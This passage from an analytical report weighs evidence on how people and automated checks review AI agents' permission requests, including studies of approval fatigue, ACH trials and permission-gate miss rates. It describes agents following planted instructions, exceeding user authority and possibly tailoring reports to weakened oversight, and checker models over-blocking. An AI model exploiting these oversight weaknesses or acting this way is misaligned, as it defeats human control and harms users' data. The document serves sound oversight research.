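*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the idea mathematically. In its model, every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes careless approval more likely, so a system that asks about fewer actions can prevent more harm. That is plausible, but it rests on the assumption that people tire in this way, and the paper includes no experiment with reviewers.

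Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In another arm of Yan's experiment, people wrote permission rules in advance and were then prompted only when those rules required their approval. They approved 67% of the bad actions in these prompts, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. This doesn't show that fewer prompts made them careless, because their rules had already filtered the actions, and someone who chooses "ask me" instead of "block" may already be inclined to say yes.

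### What an agent or an outsider could influence

The low-prevalence effect easily meets the replication requirement for an exploitable bias, since many teams have found it in laboratories and professional settings. Habituation to warnings also meets it, although much of the best evidence comes from one group of collaborators. Loss of vigilance is well established for monitoring but less relevant to prompts that wait for an answer. Controlled experiments on agent approval provide too little evidence to judge whether learned trust meets the requirement.

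Even without intending harm, an agent has some control over all four mechanisms, because it influences how many requests there are and how routine they look. Suppose a cautious company makes its agent ask permission to read files as well as delete them, which adds 800 harmless prompts a day to the original 200. The number of dangerous requests stays the same, but their share falls from one in 500 to one in 2,500. The Singapore Consensus warns that outsiders may also try to induce approval fatigue deliberately.

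Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. This could mean the agent is adapting to weaker oversight. It could also happen if routine tasks come late in the day and need only short reports, so an auditor should compare reports on the same kind of task.

The size of the effect on agent approvals is the least certain part. The 12-point fall among Anthropic's testers is the only direct estimate of how reviewers change with volume, and it may combine all four mechanisms. The app-store experiment isolates habituation better and found a 21-point difference between fixed and varied designs, but its participants saw five warnings a day instead of hundreds. The evidence justifies making irreversible deletions look different from file listings, but it is too weak to predict how many more deletions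 of customer logs this would prevent.

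## Choosing among structured analytic techniques

A reviewer who stops at an unusual request still has to reason about it well. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem with informants' reports, and train analysts in structured analytic techniques, written step-by-step procedures meant to reduce bias.

Many of these techniques go back to Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. According to Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018), their use was mostly optional for US analysts until the September 2001 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which reviews partly blamed on intelligence failures. A 2004 law then required US agencies to use them, and Britain made similar reforms.

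The best-known technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each item of evidence against several rival explanations. It mainly targets confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" that also leaves an audit trail. A 2009 US government training guide also calls it highly effective, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the guide cites no evidence.

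### Filling in the matrix

ACH has eight steps. In the first, the reviewer lists every plausible explanation, ideally so that exactly one must be true. There are three for the disk-space request:

- Disposable: the folder contains only files that nobody needs.
- Mistaken: the folder contains something valuable, and the agent has honestly misjudged it.
- Planted: the folder contains something valuable, and the agent is following an instruction that an outsider planted in material it read.

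The second step is to list the evidence. In the third, the reviewer rates each item against each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Someone who takes the agent's report at face value might produce this matrix:

| Evidence | Source | Disposable | Mistaken | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The folder's label is "old build files" | Agent | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Two subfolders contain compiler output | Agent | +2 | +1 | +1 |
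| The next build will recreate everything | Agent | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the user's request prompted the deletion | Agent | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Inconsistency score | | 0 | −2 | −4 |

In the fourth step, the reviewer removes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. Here that means the label, which fits all three. In the fifth step, the reviewer adds up only the negative ratings and picks the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. That hypothesis is "disposable", so the matrix supports deleting the customer logs.

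All the evidence came from the agent, so the matrix has the same gaps as the report. It has no entry about logs, for example, and careful scoring can't add one.

Suppose the reviewer then consults the backup system's index, which lists last month's customer logs in this folder and nowhere else. That item gets −2 for "disposable" and positive ratings for the other two. The scores become −2, −2 and −4, a tie between "disposable" and "mistaken". The sixth step is to ask what would change if an important item were wrong. The index contradicts the claim that the next build will recreate everything, so the reviewer drops that claim. The scores are now −2, 0 and −2, so "mistaken" has the highest score.

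The last two steps are to report the conclusion and list what to watch for later. By then the reviewer has refused the deletion, mostly because of the backup index, and wouldn't have needed a matrix if they had checked the index first.

### Problems with the scoring

The tie shows a weakness of ACH. The index all but proves that the folder isn't disposable, yet it can count for at most two points. If the agent had made one more reassuring claim that conflicted with "mistaken", "disposable" would still have led after the reviewer added the index. A long report can therefore outweigh a decisive record unless the reviewer removes the claims that the record disproves.

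Ignoring positive ratings also causes problems. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, even though four of the five items strongly support the first.

Small differences in how people use the scale can also reverse the result. In another of their examples, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A a score of −5. The analyst who uses −2 freely gives B −6 and so prefers A. The second gives B −5, which is a tie, and the third, who rarely uses −2, gives B −3 and prefers B. (Mandel and colleagues state the first and last results the wrong way round, but their point stands.)

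It is better to rate each item in a report as something the agent wrote, not as a fact. Analysts who follow the British defence ministry's handbook ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. An agent that had honestly misjudged the folder would also write that the next build will recreate everything, and an agent following a planted instruction might too. Rated this way, none of the four items is inconsistent with any hypothesis, so all three hypotheses score 0, which correctly shows that the report can't settle the question.

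With the index added, the scores are −2, 0 and 0, and ACH can't separate an honest mistake from a planted instruction. It has no step for base rates, meaning how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the evidence. Bayes' theorem does include them:

probability of a hypothesis after the evidence = (base rate × probability of the evidence under that hypothesis) / (sum of the same product for all hypotheses)

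Suppose that 90% of such requests concern disposable folders, 9% are honest mistakes and 1% come from planted instructions. Suppose also that the index wrongly lists valuable logs for 1% of the disposable folders and correctly lists them for half of the folders in the other two groups. Multiplying each group's share by its listing rate gives 0.009, 0.045 and 0.005. When the index lists valuable logs, the probability is therefore about 15% that the folder is disposable, 76% that the request is an honest mistake and 8% that it comes from planted instructions. The reviewer should refuse both honest mistakes and outside attacks, but they call for different follow-up.

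### The trial with 50 analysts

The most informative trial of ACH involved 50 British intelligence analysts. Two papers report it, and they should count as one piece of evidence. Mandel and colleagues analysed a questionnaire that the analysts completed after the task. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines what the same analysts wrote while they worked.

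The researchers randomly chose half of the analysts to receive a half-day of ACH training before the task and told them to use the method. The other half could work however they liked. Everyone judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% for the four tribes.

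| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

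ACH didn't help the analysts find the right answer. It may have made them less accurate, but the difference of about five points in average error could be due to chance. The trial also had little power to detect a difference between the groups because both did badly, with about a third choosing the right tribe when guessing would give a quarter.

ACH did help analysts recognise which clues were useful, and they were much better at this than the control group, probably because they had to rate every clue against every tribe. But this did not lead them to give more accurate probabilities. In the control group, people who judged the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated.

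Most of the trained analysts didn't follow the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up evidence on both sides, which is arguably the better approach. Only one applied the rating scale consistently. The trial therefore shows what happens when people use ACH after half a day of training, which is also the realistic case for a company. The bigger worry for an auditor is that nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't follow from their own matrix, so a completed matrix may not show why someone approved an action.

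This task had none of the slant that a curated report might have. The analysts knew that the prisoner had taken a truth serum and that all the figures were accurate. Both papers argue that a method that fails on such a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messier one. That is reasonable for combining numbers, but ACH might still remind people to consider an explanation nobody had listed. The trial couldn't test this, because it gave the analysts all four hypotheses.

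### Trials with misleading order and doubtful sources

An earlier trial more closely resembled a slanted report. For *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked in intelligence, to judge what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds, ordered so that early items favoured two of the three explanations. Evidence against any explanation appeared only in the last two rounds. In the researchers' view, the third explanation had the least evidence against it by the end.

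People who used ACH moved towards the third explanation, from 23% to 32% on average, while the others moved slightly away from it, from 30% to 29%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and both groups still rated one of the early favourites highest. With 12 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Cheikes and colleagues also measured whether people gave more weight to new evidence when it supported what they already believed. Among those without intelligence experience, the correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those with experience, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without. The large difference among those without experience comes from seven people in one group and five in the other. The analysis also treated nine observations from each person as if they were independent, which exaggerates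 its certainty.

The same four researchers published a journal article under the same title in 2008, also with 24 participants. It appears to describe the same trial and so adds no new evidence.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with sources of varying reliability. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case contained a background check and claims by two informants, with a reliability rating for each one. ACH users were no more consistent than a control group across several tests. For example, they were no better at giving matching answers to pairs of cases that differed only in which suspect type the evidence favoured.

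ACH users also gave weight to evidence that was almost uninformative. If an informant of unknown reliability made a claim that was only "possibly true", they tended to count it as support for what the informant had said. A reviewer might likewise count the agent's description "old build files" in favour of deletion, even after learning that the agent hadn't opened the folder.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) describes another experiment, which compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, people were less consistent after using ACH than before, and no more accurate than a control group. They also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. Agents' reports contain many such clues. "Old build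 files", "disposable" and "safe to recreate" look like three reasons, but the agent may have inferred all three from the folder's name.

Martha Whitesmith's 2019 trial also tested the effect of the order in which items were presented. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither this effect nor confirmation bias. According to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024), the sample consisted of seven British intelligence analysts and 39 university staff and students, so the results provide little evidence about analysts in particular.

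The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues gave 161 university staff and students the same kind of information in three formats. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. The standard ACH layout, which puts hypotheses in columns, did not have this benefit.

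The second part of that study questions whether analysts need ACH at all. Of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% relied on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer, compared with only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence. However, that last group had only nine people. The researchers also inferred each person's strategy from two choices, so someone who guessed could have been classified into any of the groups.

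None of these trials used a source that chose what to leave out to win approval. ACH didn't reliably help with either of two related problems, evidence presented in a misleading order and unreliable informants.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues had more success when they left the analysts alone and corrected their answers. The first correction makes probabilities add up to 100%. If none of the results falls below zero, the smallest possible adjustment is

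corrected probability = stated probability − (total of stated probabilities − 100%) / number of hypotheses

A reviewer might put "disposable" at 70%, "mistaken" at 40% and "planted" at 10%. These add up to 120%, so each is lowered by 6.7 points to bring the total to 100%, leaving about 63%, 33% and 3%. In the trial with 50 analysts, this kind of correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total did slightly better, with an error of 13 points.

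The second correction is to average several people's answers. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected probabilities reduced the error to 9 points, 61% less than the original. Most of the gain came from the first few people. Adding a second analyst and then a third each reliably improved accuracy, but adding any single analyst after that made no clear difference.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, and the typical analyst's corrected answer was no better, at 15 points. Averaging random numbers also reduces error, because the average moves towards 25% for each tribe. However, averaging the analysts' answers improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers didn't.

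For agent review, the larger difficulty is that averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If every reviewer's estimate is off by the same amount *b*, and their separate errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the typical error of an average of *n* reviewers is

√(*b*² + *s*² / *n*)

In the disk-space example, leaving out the customer logs might make every reviewer underestimate the risk by 40 points, and each reviewer might also have an independent error of 15 points. One reviewer would typically be off by about 43 points and the average of three by about 41, so three people who read the same report are barely more accurate than one. Averaging would help more if each reviewer looked at a different record.

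### Why the reviews of ACH disagree

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is the most favourable review. It assessed 12 techniques by sampling from a large body of research and found "moderate to strong evidence" for three: analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the favoured view. The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, covered six experiments and found little or no overall benefit from ACH, and possibly some harm. A 2023 review also found no support for ACH, but some for brainstorming and devil's advocacy.

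Timing explains part of the disagreement. Coulthart published a similar conclusion about ACH in a 2017 article, before the trial with 50 analysts and four of the other five experiments that Wilcox and Mandel cover. The early trials were small, and several lacked a proper control group.

The reviews also counted different things as evidence. Coulthart drew on a wide range of research, while Wilcox and Mandel looked at tests of ACH itself. Research on a related idea can support part of a technique without showing that the whole procedure works. Coulthart also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against ACH's scoring rule. An experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same.

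Mandel co-wrote four of the seven articles covered by the critical review, which report three of its six experiments, so he was partly judging his own work. But the other three experiments, by separate teams, don't show a reliable benefit either. One of them (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) involved 191 law students. Those with ACH training judged a suspect's guilt much as the control group did, and only about a third of them reported using the matrix.

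Another defence of ACH, from the reader on Hypothesis, is that Heuer's ideas are so widespread in intelligence work that analysts in the control groups may already have absorbed them. If so, trials with analysts would underestimate what the training once achieved. This could explain why experienced people gained nothing in the Iowa trial, but not the poor results among Canadian graduates and law students, who had probably never heard of Heuer.

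Artner, Girven and Bruce used a different measure in their review for the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They read 63 intelligence documents, 18 of which visibly used a structured technique, and judged that these 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the other documents. They didn't check whether the conclusions were right. The analysts who wrote the documents had also chosen when to use a technique, and may have done so for subjects that suited it. The review identified no use of ACH in the documents, so its favourable findings don't conflict with the trials.

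Heuer argued in 2009 that accuracy is a poor test of an analytic technique because even a good forecast can turn out wrong. That is a fair point about predicting a foreign election, but it is much less persuasive for a deletion request, because someone can open the folder and check what is in it. For reviewers of agent actions, the later trials should count for more than Coulthart's review, and there is no good case for training these reviewers in ACH.

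### Considering the opposite

Several shorter techniques require less work. One is considering the opposite, in which a person who leans towards one answer stops to ask why it might be wrong. Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people imagined how they would have responded if the evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views.

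The most relevant test is Brenner and colleagues' experiment on one-sided legal arguments, in which asking participants one question about the missing side cut the bias by more than half. The technique was slightly different, because participants rated the other side's case rather than constructing it. But the experiment deliberately used slanted material, so it is a better guide to curated reports than any of the ACH trials.

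The wording of a question can provide some of the same benefits. Williams and Mandel found in 2007 that people gave more accurate probabilities when the question named both possibilities, according to Dhami, Belton and Mandel. A reviewer could answer "How likely is it that this folder contains only disposable files, rather than something we need?" instead of "How likely is it that this folder is disposable?"

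Training may also help. In a 2015 study by Morewedge and colleagues, a single session with an interactive video game reduced confirmation bias immediately and for at least two months. The game gave players examples, practice and personal feedback. A company would train each reviewer once rather than add a step to every decision. However, the study measured performance on tests of bias, and reviewers might not apply what they learned to the fortieth prompt of the day.

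### Devil's advocates and people who really disagree

A devil's advocate's job is to argue against the group's preferred answer, whatever they privately think. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Coulthart concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis, but Artner and colleagues cite studies in which a devil's advocate didn't make people genuinely re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in their original view.

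In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared role-played and sincere dissent and found that sincere dissent did more to stimulate good ideas. People may discount an argument when they know the speaker is only playing a part. Nemeth's result is compatible with Coulthart's conclusion, because a devil's advocate could be better than no criticism and still worse than a colleague who really disagrees.

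In agent review, the usefulness of an objection probably depends on what the objector knows as much as on whether they are sincere. A devil's advocate who has read only the agent's report could argue that the folder might contain something important, but that is true of any folder. The person who runs the billing system may object because they know where it saves its logs, and their objection would be useful even if they argued it badly. I would therefore ask someone who owns data on the server before asking a second reviewer to play devil's advocate.

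Neither the studies that Artner and colleagues cite nor Nemeth's comparison tested whether dissent protects people from a source that leaves out evidence. A sincere dissenter with separate information should help, but that is an inference.

### Imagining the failure in advance

Another technique is the premortem, in which people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. The intelligence version is a "what if" exercise. Artner and colleagues describe one in which analysts assumed that a harmful event had occurred, then worked out its possible causes, timing and targets. They thought that it gave a strong warning, but they had no analysis done without the exercise to compare it with.

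In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem on a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the study didn't show that people became better at telling bad plans from good ones. In agent review, a technique that lowered confidence in every request would raise the false alarm rate along with the catch rate.

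For the disk-space request, the reviewer would imagine that it is next week, the deletion has caused a serious loss, and someone is asking what was in the folder. One obvious answer is "the only copy of something", a possibility the agent's report doesn't mention. The technique could help reviewers notice omissions because it draws on what they know as well as what the agent wrote. Nobody appears to have tested it against a slanted report.

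### Checking the key assumptions

In a key assumptions check, people write down what must be true for a conclusion to hold and then examine each item. Artner and colleagues describe an intelligence assessment in which analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared view. For each assumption, the analysts listed the evidence for and against it, the gaps in their information and what would follow if it were wrong.

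The deletion depends on at least three assumptions: the folder contains only build output, the next build will recreate it, and no other program uses it. The agent has verified none of them. Writing them down lets someone check each one instead of relying on a vague feeling of safety.

This technique is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Artner and colleagues cite no controlled trial of it, and it isn't among the three techniques that Coulthart's review found to have good support. It also depends on the reviewer noticing the assumption that matters. A reviewer who has never heard of the billing system may list the first two assumptions and miss the third.

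### Comparing cost and evidence

I estimated the times below for the shorter techniques, assuming a single request like the disk-space deletion. The time for ACH comes from the Iowa trial, where participants needed up to two hours for the exercise, including a tutorial for those who used ACH.

| Technique | Bias it targets | Time | Test against a slanted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH | Favouring an early explanation | Up to two hours for 60 items | Misleading order only; no reliable benefit |
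| Considering the opposite | Neglecting the other side | Under a minute | One-sided arguments; a related question cut the bias by more than half |
| Devil's advocacy | Agreeing too early | 10 minutes and a second person | None found |
| Imagining the failure | Overconfidence in a plan | Two or three minutes | None found |
| Key assumptions check | Leaving assumptions unexamined | Five minutes | None found |
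| Averaging three reviewers | Individual error | Two more people's time | None found; can't remove a shared error |

Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed mentioned that many analysts find structured analytic techniques too slow, especially for urgent work. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, one in three had never used them. Use was clearly related to training and belief in the techniques' value, but not to time pressure. Reviewers may therefore skip even a quick technique if they think it is pointless.

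Considering the opposite is the technique most worth trying in agent review, because it takes little effort and a closely related technique has worked against one-sided evidence. It should end with a check, since the reviewer otherwise couldn't know whether the objection was true. The reviewer could write down the strongest reason to refuse the request, then name a record, other than the agent's report, that would show whether the reason applies. If the reason is "Another program may keep its only copy here," the reviewer could check the backup index or the file listing, either of which would reveal the customer logs.

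## Setting up a review procedure and checking that it works

If a reviewer spends one minute checking a record before each approval, 200 requests a day take more than three hours. A review procedure should therefore start by reducing the number of actions that reach a person. The remaining steps are to show the reviewer good evidence, delay showing the agent's verdict, save slower methods for high-stakes decisions, and measure the results.

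### Deciding which actions need a person

Two questions sort most actions: how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone could undo it.

| | Little harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let it run | Automated check, then review of the finished work |
| Hard to undo | Automated check | A person approves it before it runs |

Fixed rules can enforce any limit the company can state exactly, such as "never delete anything outside the project folder". The disk-space deletion belongs in the bottom right cell because the folder holds the only copy of the customer logs.

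The company can also make the action easier to undo. If the agent has to copy the folder to cheaper storage before deleting it, and the copy is kept for 30 days, the server gains the same space and someone can still restore the logs. This works even if the reviewer doesn't notice the logs, so it is worth doing before trying to improve the reviewer.

Automated checks are good at stopping obvious danger. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers approved most of them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes another test, in which none of 720 attempts to plant hostile instructions succeeded against three Anthropic models running the check, though he wants more independent confirmation. But *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on deliberately ambiguous tasks, the check missed 81% of actions that went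 beyond the user's authority. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% for real work.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) help explain such misses in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran three coding agents on the same 128 ambiguous tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the permission check approved the action. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

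The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change, and repeated the checks on the same actions.

| Agent | Bad actions missed, original request | Bad actions missed, limits stated | Acceptable actions blocked, original request | Acceptable actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
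| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. Under the original requests, each agent made changes that went too far in between 13 and 54 of its 128 tasks. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed such an action. These limits were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key. A sentence from an ordinary user would leave gaps, but "delete only files that the build tool created" still excludes the customer logs and takes a few seconds to write.

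A stronger model isn't a reliable substitute for clear limits. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 when researchers gave its check a stronger model, but only because that model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 acceptable actions rose from 23 to 134, so a company that recorded only the catch rate would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

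People are most useful when the right decision depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as where the billing system saves its logs. This is an inference, because no study described here compares people with automated checks on ambiguous tasks. A company that wants people to make these decisions may have to arrange it deliberately, because Claude Code sessions now start with the automated check by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

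### How often to ask

With fewer prompts, an agent can do more work before anyone notices a mistake. The vendor blog Hyrax cites Anthropic data showing that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than under the previous default.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a trade-off. Frequent checks take time, but a late check leaves more steps to search and redo. In simplified form, if each step succeeds with probability *p* and the user checks after *n* steps, the expected time spent on that check is

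time to check + (1 − *p*^*n*) × time to find, correct and redo the error

If each step is 90% reliable, a check after ten steps will find an error 65% of the time, and a check after five will find one 41% of the time. The researchers' full model compares all possible schedules and picks the fastest.

In one study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 265 seconds with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with scheduled checks along the way, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task about 4.5% slower when the error came late.

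The study measured time but not how many errors people missed. The model also assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, which isn't true if the step deleted the only copy of something. Irreversible actions therefore need a check immediately before they run, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks of this kind for future work.

People in the study also wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often failed at them. Clearing disk space seems easy too, so a company should decide how often to check it based on the agent's record on that type of task rather than how hard the task looks.

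### Showing what the action would do

A command that is harmless in one folder can be disastrous in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing build output. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only the build folder, while in another it also removes the source code and its history.

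The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files change, what the command tries to send over the network and whether it reads passwords. An AI model then reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep or undo the changes.

The test of Caper used 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it. Without the report of the command's effects, the model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe versions, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Asking a model to predict the effects instead of running the command also reduced harm, but 61.8% of the safe versions were still blocked, so the drop in false blocks came from running the commands.

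Caper's approver is a model, and people may respond differently. When the approver was a weaker model, the report cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Clear evidence can make a poor judge more lenient without making it better at spotting danger, and the same could happen with a hurried reviewer.

In the approval experiment described earlier, Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts with 20 volunteers each. The most detailed prompt quoted the user's original instructions, linked the relevant earlier steps and stated the combined consequence. For example, reviewers read that an attachment contained raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The user had allowed only summary totals, but reviewers had to notice the conflict themselves.

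| Prompt | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Stating the consequence may have helped more than supplying the facts alone, but after statistical adjustment its effect on approvals of bad requests ranged from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Its clearest advantage over the full log was that people decided faster, though they still took twice as long as with the short description.

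The source of the consequence statement matters as much as its wording. Hossain and colleagues took their statements from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. For the disk-space request, the statement could be "This would permanently delete the only copy of 31 customer log files", based on a trial run and the backup system.

### Judging before seeing the agent's verdict

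The reviewer should see the evidence and record a judgement before the agent's label and verdict appear. Wu and colleagues found in *Bias by Necessity* that anchors have less influence when they come late.

Designers call such a pause a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. The best-known test is a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in single-decision tasks. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

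Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking people questions about an AI's plan helps them assess it. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, three of which had an error in the plan. Before giving a final assessment, some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions question produced the most accurate feedback, but the only significant difference was between it and the "what if" question. It did not significantly improve on asking no question.

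An adjusted analysis in the same paper seems to show the opposite, that the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback. But it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and it makes people look more accurate on the tasks with errors, where the raw results show they were less accurate. The analysis probably modeled the odds of inaccurate feedback by mistake. If so, the assumptions question did lead to more accurate feedback than having no question, but the researchers would need to confirm this.

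The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, ran a larger experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants compared the number of babies born in the US each day with either 100 or 50,000, then estimated the number of births. BIT told them that the figure they were given for comparison was random. Without AI, the higher figure raised the median estimate by 24,000. Among people who had to send the AI at least one message before answering, the higher figure raised it by only 2,000.

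People consulted the AI before giving their estimate, so this wasn't a test of judging first. An AI can look up or recall roughly how many babies are born, so it may have replaced a useless number with a good one. For a reviewer, the equivalent is opening the backup index, not thinking harder about the agent's report. But in a question about magazine subscriptions, AI advice made people more susceptible to a decoy option.

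The extra step raised median completion time from six minutes to nearly ten, partly because people had to wait for the AI's answers. The share of people who finished fell from 94% to 70%, and to 65% for a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. Those who stayed may have been more patient or careful, which could exaggerate the benefit. Reviewers usually can't leave in the middle of a task, but they can switch prompts off or type anything to get past a required box.

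Making a judgement before seeing advice may also make people resist good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of financial choices and saw an AI's advice after each initial choice. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice over time, although it was always sound. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with their own judgement. Everyone chose before seeing the advice, so the study can't show whether that order caused the decline.

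Judging first is therefore reasonable but unproven for agent approvals. It makes sense for the few actions in the bottom right cell of the table, where a ten-second delay does little harm. The reviewer would see the folder's path and the effects of deleting it, choose "approve", "refuse" or "hold", and estimate the risk. The screen would then reveal the label "old build files" and the agent's verdict. Anyone who switches from refusing to approving should have to name the new fact that changed their mind. Mitchell and colleagues point out that recording the first judgement also creates an audit trail, from which an auditor can calculate the weight of advice.

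Reviewers shouldn't face a countdown while they do this, because pathologists in a study by Rosbach and colleagues gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

### Extra analysis and a second reviewer

For the most serious decisions, the reviewer can also think of a reason their initial judgment might be wrong and check that reason against a record. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) isn't worth the time, given its poor results in trials.

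A second reviewer is another option, but two careless reviewers don't make a careful one. If each has a catch rate of *C* and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one refuses a bad action is

1 − (1 − *C*)²

Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of unacceptable actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25% if their errors were independent. They would catch about 20% if they tended to miss the same actions and their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Two reviewers would also refuse more acceptable actions than one would. If each independently refused 3% of acceptable actions, together they would refuse about 6%.

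The second reviewer should look at different evidence from the first. Two people who read the same report miss the same information, and each may check less because they expect the other to check. For the disk-space request, the first reviewer could read the description of the deletion's effects while someone who owns data on the server checks the file listing. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the output they approve. An engineer whose work has stopped because the disk is full, for example, has a strong reason to approve the deletion.

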